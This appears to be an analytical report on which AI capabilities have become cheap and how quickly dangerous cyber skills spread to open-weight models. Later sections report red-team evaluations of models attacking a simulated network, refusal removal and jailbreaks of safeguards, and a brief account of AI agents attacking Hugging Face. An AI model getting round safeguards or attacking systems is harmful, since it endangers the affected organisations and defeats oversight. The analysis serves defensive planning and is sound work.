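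Some obstacles lie outside the software. An agent can write the code that connects a model to an insurer's claims system in an afternoon, but a manager has to grant it access, and the insurer remains liable for what it pays out. Better agents might also increase the leader's advantage at first, because if integration is long and difficult, the best model will be able to do it before the others can.

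Later GitHub data should help settle this. If agents are taking over review and release as well as writing code, releases should start to rise almost as fast as commits. If commits keep climbing while releases barely move, people are probably still the bottleneck, and most companies would gain more from removing that bottleneck than from switching to a slightly better model.

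## Which capabilities have become cheap and common, and which remain scarce?

Ordinary writing, competition mathematics and routine coding are now close to commodities. The ability to solve the hardest mathematics problems, complete long projects autonomously or do AI research remains scarce. Cheap models do a growing share of the work, but most of the revenue still comes from expensive ones.

### Three tests of a commodity

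A commodity has several independent suppliers, a falling price for the same quality, and buyers who switch when they find it cheaper elsewhere. A capability can meet only some of these conditions.

Suppliers can look more independent than they are. Ten hosting companies may compete to run Kimi K3, but all ten depend on Moonshot to develop its successor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude through their clouds, but they are not independent suppliers because Anthropic could withdraw the model from all three.

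The leading developers compete harder than they once did. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. The Decoder counts 17 changes of leader since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. This is evidence of rivalry, but it doesn't show that there are many suppliers, because two companies taking turns could produce the same count.

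For the price test, quality has to stay fixed, and the price that matters is that of a finished job:

cost of a job = tokens used × price per token

A job that takes 20,000 tokens on a model priced at $10 per million tokens costs 20 cents. If a model priced at $2 per million needs 150,000 tokens for the same job, the job costs 30 cents, despite the lower token price.

Surveys of what buyers plan to do are weak evidence of switching. Actual shifts in token use and spending are better evidence. These two measures can differ a lot, because a company may use a cheap model for easy work and an expensive one for the rest.

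### How fast prices fall

Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that could match the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks. The price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 could beat its score on graduate-level science questions for 12 cents. A trend line through the cheapest models in between falls about 40-fold a year. The 900-fold rate is for matching GPT-4o's score on the same questions, but it comes from four models over seven months, which is too short a time to expect the rate to last.

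Newer models often write far more tokens per answer, which these figures ignore. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated what it cost to run each model through a whole benchmark. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and fitted this equation:

log(price) = constant + b₁ × log-odds of the score + b₂ × time

Among the models that offered the best scores for their price, the price of a given score in science and mathematics fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The price appeared to fall at a similar rate for software repair, but that estimate is based on only 21 prices.

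Better algorithms seem to cut prices about threefold each year. Competition probably lowered them too. Among models that scored 40 to 60 per cent on the science questions, closed models suddenly became much cheaper while open-weight models did not. Better technology should have made both cheaper, so Gundlach and colleagues suspect that competition forced the owners of closed models to cut their margins.

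The cost of running the *best* model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year over the same period, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. If this year's best model costs $100 to run through a benchmark, then even at the slowest of these rates, next year's best will cost $300. That is 15 times the $20 it will cost by then to run a model as good as this year's.

Some mathematics has become cheaper because models use fewer tokens to solve it. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27 per cent on a set of university-level problems. In December GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about Epoch AI's data. The cost may have fallen less than the number of tokens. If each GPT-5.2 token cost three times as much as an o4-mini token, the bill would fall by 65 per cent instead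 of 88.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports a much slower fall in prices, which halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models. This probably doesn't contradict the faster estimates. This year's economy model is much better than last year's, so a buyer who stays in the same tier gets much of the progress as higher quality.

### Frontier performance on a gaming computer

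In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Alibaba's small Qwen3 30B-A3B model, from July 2025, scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. But it was slightly behind o1 on science questions and in human preference votes.

Memory limits which models a gaming computer can run. At four bits per weight, a model with 30 billion weights needs about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming card with 32 gigabytes. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need about 1,400 gigabytes. The best open-weight models are therefore far too big, and the ones that fit are smaller models that have caught up with older leading models.

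Epoch AI warns that small open models are especially likely to be tuned for benchmarks, and the estimate is more than a year old. But developers have continued to release powerful models that run on hardware individuals can buy. Patience (2026) reports in *Edition 15* of his newsletter that in October 2026 Meta published an open-weight model with 816 billion weights that runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers.

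### Furniture assembly: from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months

Until recently, AI models were weak at spatial reasoning. The idea of testing it with furniture seems to have come from a staff retreat at Epoch AI. The team laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI systems the manual, and asked which step each part first appeared in.

Epoch AI's later benchmark uses 60 photographs from three furniture builds. Scores rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and in September 2026 open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones. The test is small, but if each photograph counted as one question, an 80 per cent score would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, far too little to explain the rise.

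AI systems did much worse in a study led by researchers at Cornell, which asked two dozen of them multiple-choice questions about videos of furniture assembly, such as which parts connect and what comes next. People answered more than 94 per cent correctly and the best AI system about 41 per cent, according to *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together*, a summary by the radio station 101.5 The Fox. The systems included GPT-5, from August 2025, so the study may have tested older models than the ones that scored 80 per cent. Following a part through a video is also a different task from interpreting a photograph. Models have clearly improved at one kind of spatial reasoning, but it is too early to call spatial reasoning in general a commodity.

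### The capabilities compared

The table shows how eight capabilities do on the tests, with mathematics split in two because its easy and hard parts give opposite results. Prices are per million tokens and come from Epoch AI. The coding lag comes from Cloutier and colleagues. A dash marks a cell without good evidence.

| Capability | Open-weight lag | Price of a fixed level | Suppliers | Main obstacle |
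|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and answering questions | About 4 months, on a general index | GPT-4's level: $37.50 to $0.07 in 19 months | Many | Little for everyday use |
| Competition mathematics | Often too small to measure | GPT-4 Turbo's level: $15 to $0.12 in 13 months | Many | Little |
| Hardest mathematics | — | — | A few | Probably compute |
| Everyday coding | 5 to 6 months | GPT-4's level on short functions: $37.50 to $0.10 in 16 months | Many | People's time to review the code |
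| Spatial reasoning | About 7 months on one test | — | Several, at older levels | — |
| Factual recall | — | GPT-4's level on general knowledge: $37.50 to $0.18 in 23 months | Many for common facts | Number of weights |
| Long autonomous projects | — | — | Two developers lead | Probably compute and practice |
| AI research | — | — | Two developers lead | Compute for experiments |
| Robotics | — | — | — | Reliability |

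The prices are for capability levels that were impressive in 2023 and are ordinary now. They show how cheap an old capability becomes, but not the price of matching today's leaders. Writing short functions is also a much easier test than everyday coding is now.

Recall of facts that many texts repeat is common, but recall of rare facts remains scarce because small models have less room to store them. Many users can get around this with a harness that lets the model search the web.

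The closest evidence on long projects is indirect. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Nathan Lambert (2026) finds that open models are less robust in use and that he has to restart agents built on them more often than Claude or Codex. An agent that needs frequent restarts can't work alone for long, even if it does each part of the job well.

GDPx, Kan and colleagues' benchmark of expert work, has 206 tasks, including some in chip design, hardware design and AI research. The best model scored 12 per cent on 1 November 2026, and the best score had risen to 19.3 per cent by 26 November. OpenAI's models had the best score at almost every price, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the best value only at the very lowest prices. A year earlier, Gundlach and colleagues had found that open-weight models were the best value on science questions at low and middle prices. On hard enough work,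 a cheaper model can cost more overall because it needs more attempts or never succeeds.

GDPx's difficulty also helps reconcile its results with Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which describes the gap between top models as shrinking and expects developers to compete more on cost and reliability. But GDPx's makers chose fields where they expected the best models to matter most, so its results are weak evidence about the average job.

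The evidence is weakest for robotics. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) review what robots can do in industry, homes and navigation, and warn that robots may appear to have solved a task in a demonstration and still fail at it in deployment. Videos from two companies therefore can't establish that one trails the other. Establishing that would require testing both companies' robots on the same task, in places new to both.

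### Cheap substitutes and growing revenue

Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has grown quickly even though models nearly as good as the best are cheap. Its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than three times what it earned in all of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*.

Buyers have switched some of their work to open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, open-weight models handled 72 per cent of traffic in September 2026 but received 27 per cent of spending, according to figures from the consulting firm Capgemini that Marchandon reported in *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*. On a similar service run by the software company Vercel, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 7 per cent at the end of 2025 to 71 per cent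 in September, when open-weight models received 23 per cent of spending, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*.

Both services exist to make switching easy, so their customers are not typical. In a survey of 200 companies, cited in Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud*, open-weight models accounted for just over a third of business tokens, up from 23 per cent a year earlier.

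A leading AI company can lose most of the market's tokens and still earn more, as long as total use grows quickly. Suppose a customer buys 100 jobs from Anthropic in one year at $1 each. The next year it has 550 jobs, and it sends 150 to Anthropic at the same price and 400 to an open-weight model at 13 cents each. The lower price reflects Capgemini's finding that open-weight tokens were 87 per cent cheaper on average. The open-weight model accounts for 73 per cent of the jobs and 26 per cent of the spending, close to the shares on OpenRouter. Anthropic's revenue from this customer rises from $100 to $150.

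Whether a company should pay for the better model depends on what a mistake costs. The expensive model is worth buying when

extra price per job < reduction in failure rate × cost of a failure

If a more expensive model adds $7 to each job but cuts the failure rate from 20 to 10 per cent, it pays for itself once a failure costs more than $70. A bug that takes an engineer two hours to find could easily cost that much, but a clumsy summary of a customer's complaint would not.

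Some large companies seem to sort their work in roughly this way. The American telecoms company AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day and runs some 40 per cent of its AI work on open models, a share it aims to raise to 70 per cent within a year. The dating app Tinder expected in January to spend about $1 million on AI in 2026, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year. It now sends some of its users' requests to open-weight models. Both cases come from the Financial Times, as relayed in 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). Tinder's chief technology officer thinks today's best models are already good enough for about 90 per cent of the company's tasks, which would give it little reason to pay for better models for those tasks.

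The customers who do need the best models spend heavily. The payments company Ramp, which tracks more than 70,000 American businesses, found that 1 per cent of companies account for 80 per cent of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. This figure comes from a repost, Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026), so it deserves some caution. The same article cites another data company's estimate that the top 1 per cent of Anthropic's customers brought in 46 per cent of its revenue in August, up from 25 per cent a year earlier. Because spending is so concentrated, revenue can keep growing while thousands of smaller customers move their routine work elsewhere.

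Anthropic's revenue can fall quickly if a few large customers leave. Two unnamed customers provided nearly a quarter of it in 2025. Bloomberg Opinion reports that Microsoft and Meta, both major customers, have since cut their internal use of Claude in favour of their own systems.

### Signs of pressure on frontier prices

Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 to 50 per cent in the third quarter, down from 140 per cent in an earlier quarter of 2026. Freedom Bunker reports that Ramp's customers used more tokens in August and September but spent hardly any more on them. Ramp's economist thinks the main reason is falling prices for frontier models. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each charged 20 per cent less for a new flagship than for the model it replaced, according to TecAdmin's price list (2026).

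Patience argues that open-weight models don't need to win customers to hold prices down, because buyers who could switch to them can demand discounts. This is plausible, but Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with each other. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic is strict about discounts once customers have used up the tokens they bought, which gives OpenAI an opportunity to be more flexible. OpenAI also undercuts its own flagship, Astra. It claims that GPT-6.2 Sol scores within half a point of Astra on one coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost.

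Flagship models are still priced far above commodity levels. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $40 per million output tokens, while Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max costs $4.50. Prices also don't always fall. Google launched two of its Gemini 4 models at an introductory price that is scheduled to double on 1 December.

Lambert thinks the leaders have to keep finding valuable new uses for AI, because their customers would gladly replace them for existing uses. If agentic coding stops improving and open models catch up, much of the leaders' revenue would depend on customer relationships, habit and better products. Revenue growth is therefore evidence that the leaders still sell something scarce, but not that any one capability stays scarce for long.

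### Scarce by choice: Claude Mythos 5.2

Sometimes a capability is scarce because its owner restricts who can buy it. Claude Mythos 5.2 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 and has the same price, but it has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic offers it only to organisations that pass a verification programme and to business customers through a security product.

When a capability is scarce because its developer restricts access, the developer can serve another customer by changing its rules. Anthropic, for example, could offer Mythos 5.2 to everyone who can buy Fable 5.2. A university that lacks the chips for frontier AI research faces a different kind of scarcity, because it can't get them by changing a rule. The two kinds often occur together, since very few developers can build a model like Mythos 5.2, and the one that builds it decides who may use it.

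A chip shortage lasts until someone builds or buys more chips, but a capability that developers choose to withhold stays scarce only while every developer that has it withholds it. A single open-weight release can end that scarcity permanently. Developers can also plan to withhold a capability only briefly. Google, for example, gave Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders in late October 2026 and released it generally on 10 November.

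Refusals can distort benchmark rankings too. Gemini 4 Neon did best on GDPx's biology tasks, but Kan and colleagues think this is probably because the models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused more of them. The ranking may therefore not mean that Google's model is more capable in biology.

Developers also restrict models for commercial reasons. Alibaba has published the weights of many models but not those of Qwen4-Max. Meta released a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, in October and published the weights of its 816-billion-parameter model three days later.

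### What predicts quick copying?

Three features might make a capability spread quickly: a machine can check the output, which helps with reinforcement learning; anyone can query the model through a public service, which allows distillation; and the model is cheap to run, which lets many companies offer it.

Competition mathematics and everyday coding fit this pattern well, with all three features and many suppliers. AI research is the opposite case. Experiments are expensive, it can take weeks to learn whether an idea was good, and developers can keep their best research models in-house. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up around the release of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify, which is also consistent with the importance of checking.

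Many companies sell models that write ordinary prose, even though no machine can reliably tell good prose from bad. This is probably because a model can learn to write well by imitating text, without practising against an automatic checker. High running costs did not keep reasoning models scarce either. OpenAI's o1 was expensive, but within months DeepSeek's R1 rivalled it at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI. A high launch price may even attract competitors, because it gives them room to undercut.

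Kimi K3 was still far behind the best American models on FrontierMath's hardest problems, even though a machine can check many of the answers and the public can query those models. So a fourth necessary condition seems to be that the follower's own model already succeeds some of the time, because otherwise the checker has no correct answers to reward.

Adding a condition to explain an exception is easy once the results are known, and nine rows with many empty cells can't test a four-part rule. The effect of public access is especially hard to judge because the public can query a model for nearly everything in the table. Professional work in law, accounting and healthcare would be a fairer test. Public models already attempt this work, but grading it often takes an expert and much of the data is private. Lambert expects open models to struggle there. Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026. If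 open-weight models match it on such work by June 2027, about as quickly as they usually catch up on public benchmarks, machine checking matters less than the mathematics and coding results suggest.

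## How long do defenders have before a dangerous capability spreads?

Defenders seem to get about four to seven months in cyber security, the field where testers have measured the spread of a dangerous capability most closely. A good software team can repair a lot in that time, but some users take months to install a finished fix, and replacing a government's encryption takes years.

### The adaptation buffer and what ends it

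In 2025, the policy researcher Helen Toner proposed the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous capability first appearing and becoming widely available. During that time, few people can misuse the capability, and everyone else has a chance to prepare for when many can.

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights gives up all of these controls. Anyone can then copy the file, share it and run it unmonitored, and further training can remove the model's refusals of harmful requests. The developer can't recall the copies, so the buffer for that capability ends permanently.

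The buffer is a forward-looking lag, but nearly all published figures are backward-looking, so they are only a rough guide to how long defenders have now. Defenders also can't use the part of the buffer that passes before they learn of the capability, such as the six weeks when only Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview.

### AISI's test of two open-weight models

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber capabilities since 2023. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier. The estimate covers Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

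The first part of the test had 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need: 18 suit someone technical with little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with over ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task.

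The second part was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. To take it over, a model had to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published | June 2026 | April 2026 |
| Lag on the narrow tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
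| Lag on the network | just under 7 months | more than 7 months |
| Cost of a full-length network run | $46 | $1.19 |
| Cost per narrow task | $6.12 | $0.28 |
| Cost per narrow task for the closed model it matched | $15.17 | $12.50 |

The costs per task include only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. A full-length network run cost about $85 with either closed model, Claude Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.5. All the costs are based on advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so its real costs may have differed.

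AISI sums up the results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This range slightly understates V4-Pro's lag on the network, which must be longer than seven months because V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when it came out. The lag shrank most clearly on the narrow tasks, where both models' lags were below the entire 2025 range. The results cover only two models, though AISI thinks it slightly underestimated them because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

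AISI also warns that the result doesn't show whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, one of the largest AISI has seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models from just before that jump.

### Why the lag was longer on the network

Small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would finish 32 steps in a row 72 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for a model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry some of them.

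GLM-5.2's runs look different from this simple picture. On average it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the particular skill that the next step needed, or it may have lost track of what it was doing. AISI says it can't tell which from the record of steps alone. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber skills, offers some support for the second explanation. In Irregular's multi-stage challenges, GLM-5.2 often finished the opening stages but never solved a whole challenge. Kimi K3, which was better at keeping track of what it was doing across several systems, got further.

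AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because the institute has fewer networks than tasks. The network also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, which makes it easier in that respect than most real networks.

### Kimi K3: one success in ten

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together just before Moonshot published its weights. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached an average of step 17 of the attack on the same network. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models had reached step 28.5. K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. The best of those succeeded six or seven times in ten.

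An unreliable attacker can make up for some of this by trying again. If K3 really succeeds one time in ten, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

and 22 runs bring it to 90 per cent. A model that succeeds seven times in ten needs two. At tens of dollars a run, 22 runs are affordable for a criminal. But one success in ten is too small a sample to fix the rate (anything from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent would fit), and in a guarded network the first failed attempt might give the attacker away.

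K3 did much worse at building exploits, which are code or data that use a flaw in a program to make it do something it shouldn't. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for the gap. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, those answers would have contained little about attacks, because Anthropic's safeguards block such requests. This is a guess, though it fits the scores. If it is right, refusing dangerous requests also gives defenders more time by keeping the answers out of rivals' training data.

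### Five months from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Blocked answers did not hold Z.ai back for long. GLM-5.3, launched on 14 August 2026, used the same base model as GLM-5.2, but Z.ai improved it through more post-training, including practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai's reported score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent in two months, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The company said the cyber skills had improved faster than it expected.

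Anthropic then ran its own tests, described in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Z.ai's 54.4 per cent is also close to the 57.2 per cent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview in July, although the benchmark setups differed.

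On this benchmark, an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview a little under five months after Mythos Preview's launch, or about six months after Anthropic's staff first had it. This partly answers the question AISI left open in July. scaling01 had expected Chinese models to take 11 months to match Mythos Preview on a general index, so a dangerous skill can arrive well before the broader ability that people track.

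Anthropic sells closed models and gains if people distrust open ones. The jyn.dev post *a year to fix security* notes this motive, but its author had reached the same conclusion before Anthropic published its tests.

Other measurements suggest a slightly longer lag. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind closed models on its index of cyber benchmarks. GLM-5.3 would be level with the closed models of January or February if the lag is counted back from its launch, or with those of March or April, which might include Mythos Preview, if it is counted back from October. According to a newsletter summary on 4o4-ai, an earlier study put Z.ai's GLM-5 behind by 5.7 months, using 291 tasks that security professionals had helped to time. Although the estimates use different tests and models, most fall between four and seven months.

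### Days to build an attack, months to install a fix

Five months is plenty of time to write a software fix, but not necessarily enough for users to install it. Until they do, the published fix can help attackers, because the changed code shows where the flaw was.

Using a security fix to work out an attack used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic says frontier models have largely removed this bottleneck. Mythos Preview built working attacks from 16 of 39 recent fixes to Firefox and Windows without human help.

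By October an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could also turn software fixes into working attacks. Epoch AI gave it access to Firefox's public code changes, where fixes appear before the update reaches users. The model developed working attacks on six successive Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop, according to a Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Epoch AI told Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla closed a flaw that all six attacks had relied on. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 was spent, though a better model might succeed.

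For any one fix, a user's exposure is

exposure = days until the fix is installed − days needed to build an attack

with both counted from the day the fix becomes public. Suppose a hospital installs fixes after 30 days. If an attack takes 45 days to build, the hospital is never exposed. If it takes two, the hospital is exposed for 28 days, and this happens again with every serious fix.

Some users do wait that long. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, largely to protect people who are slow to update. Browsers are an easy case because they usually update themselves, but a hospital may have to test a fix on its own equipment or wait for a supplier to approve it.

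Defenders have one period of several months to find and repair old flaws before attackers have the same tools. After that, users' protection depends on how quickly each new fix reaches them.

### Encryption takes years to replace

Changing encryption is much slower still. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack on lattice-based encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack is purely theoretical. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe.

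In a more worrying announcement two days later, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems "currently in use". The officials added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and others then urged organisations to switch to post-quantum encryption as soon as possible.

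Nobody has officially said what the discoveries are. The Standard's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic found the flaws, and that RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, is not affected.

American and British cyber officials want the switch to new encryption methods completed by the start of 2031, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. US government agencies have until 2035, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems, according to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*. Even the 2031 date is about 49 months away, seven to twelve times as long as a buffer of four to seven months.

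The comparison is rough, because a model's average lag doesn't show when it could rediscover a particular flaw. The announcements prompted Raschka to calculate that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best public closed one. But Anthropic used unreleased models for its lattice work, and if the undisclosed flaws also came from unreleased models, followers are more than 93 days behind. On the other hand, rivals now know that such flaws exist, and from the report about RSA they also know one place not to look.

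Secrecy about the flaw matters more here than who has which model, because a published method for breaking a code can spread in a day, while rebuilding a model's abilities takes months of training. The buffer also doesn't protect messages that someone has already intercepted. The NSA says that adversaries are storing encrypted data now to decrypt when they can, and switching to better encryption in 2031 won't protect anything they stored before then.

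### Early access for defenders

A developer can let selected defenders use a dangerous model before anyone else. Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla partly credits its improved methods for steering the models and filtering their results, so a less skilled organisation with the same access would probably have found fewer bugs.

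Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders can now win "decisively". Mozilla writes that until recently nobody expected to get rid of exploits completely, and that the practical aim was to make them so expensive that only attackers with nearly unlimited budgets could afford them.

Epoch AI's result casts doubt on that view. Six months after Mozilla's big clean-up, GLM-5.3 could still attack six consecutive Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, which is far from an unlimited budget. Each attack relied partly on fixes that Mozilla had written but not yet delivered, and partly on a flaw that had not been published. The April work surely removed many flaws, but the number of bugs repaired does not indicate how many remain.

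People can also find flaws faster than they can fix them. Z.ai says that it and Chinese security teams found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. When it launched GLM-5.3, it had publicly disclosed 53 of the flaws and was still notifying many of the affected projects. Volunteers with little time maintain many open-source projects, and someone has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and get users to install it.

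Early access therefore works best for a few organisations that write widely used software and can update it quickly. It is very valuable when one repair protects hundreds of millions of people, but it helps much less for those who have to install the repairs. The jyn.dev post describes installation as the hard part.

### Delayed and withheld weights

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks and gave selected security partners access while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most cyber-capable models and have no plans to end the restriction, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

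An extra two weeks would lengthen a buffer of four to seven months by about 7 to 12 per cent. A large software company could use the time to repair its worst flaws, but most organisations would hardly notice the difference. Strengthening the safeguards achieves little if users can later remove them. For example, Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while keeping most of the model's ordinary abilities.

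GLM-5.2's safeguards had gaps even before anyone altered them. CAISI found that it refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused when asked to develop exploits step by step as an agent. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety organisation SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the test. Another organisation, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of closed models from xAI and Google, but the developer of a closed model can block such a method for every user once it learns of it.

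Withholding weights for longer helps only until another capable developer publishes. If three developers reach the same capability in March, April and May, and the first never publishes, defenders gain one month. If the second doesn't publish either, defenders gain two. A rule that binds only some developers has the same weakness. The White House's voluntary framework for cyber-risk reviews covers some closed frontier models but reportedly not open-weight ones, whose release would end the time defenders have to prepare.

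### The case for open models in defence

Defenders use open-weight models too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

Open weights have practical advantages for defenders. A bank can examine an attack on its own machines without sending confidential records to another company, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model during an emergency. A closed model may also refuse to help, because studying an attack looks much like preparing one. That matters most to organisations that aren't on a leading developer's list of approved users. Companies have started to build open-weight models specifically for defence, such as Cisco's Antares, which looks for flaws in code.

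SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls Delangue's argument overstated and thinks developers should not open-source dangerous capabilities, mainly because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, which locks up a victim's files and demands payment, can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't, so if both get the same new tool on the same day, the gang will be using it first.

Hugging Face, unlike a hospital, has engineers who can put a new model to work within hours. Delangue's example shows that skilled defenders can benefit from open weights, while Papadatos is worried about those who lack such skills. Both can be right, in which case whether open weights do more good than harm depends on how many potential victims are skilled.

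The time available to defenders also depends on what the model is good at. Z.ai's figures allow a rough comparison between finding known flaws, which defenders need most, and building exploits, which attackers need most.

| Z.ai's reported score | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% | +7.3 points |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% | +30.0 points |

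GLM-5.2 was already good at the first and poor at the second, so its release gave defenders a useful tool and attackers a limited one. GLM-5.3 mostly improved at building exploits. The two benchmarks don't share a scale, and defenders also build exploits to check which flaws are serious. Still, the case for publishing the weights looks stronger for GLM-5.2 than for GLM-5.3.

### Preparing for a capability that will spread anyway

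Some defences work no matter who has the capability or how they got it. Bernardi and colleagues call this approach societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread instead of trying to stop it from spreading.

For software, the most direct step is to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, as Epoch AI recommends. If the hospital in the earlier example installed fixes within five days instead of 30, its exposure to an attack that is ready two days after a fix is published would fall from 28 days to three. But a faulty update can stop equipment from working, so some delay for testing is reasonable.

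For encryption, the equivalent is to design systems so that an organisation can quickly replace a broken method. A group of cryptographers that reviewed Anthropic's lattice result recommended this. They also recommended hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. This advice matters because the new standards that governments are urging everyone to adopt are mostly based on lattices.

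Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, treats the episode as a model of how to handle such discoveries, because Anthropic told several cryptographers privately in November and outside experts had checked the practical consequences before it published. She is less happy about the days of rumours before publication. Private warning worked well for a flaw that nobody can exploit yet. It has not yet been shown to work for the undisclosed discoveries, which are harder to handle because more organisations need to act and each extra person who knows the details makes a leak more likely.

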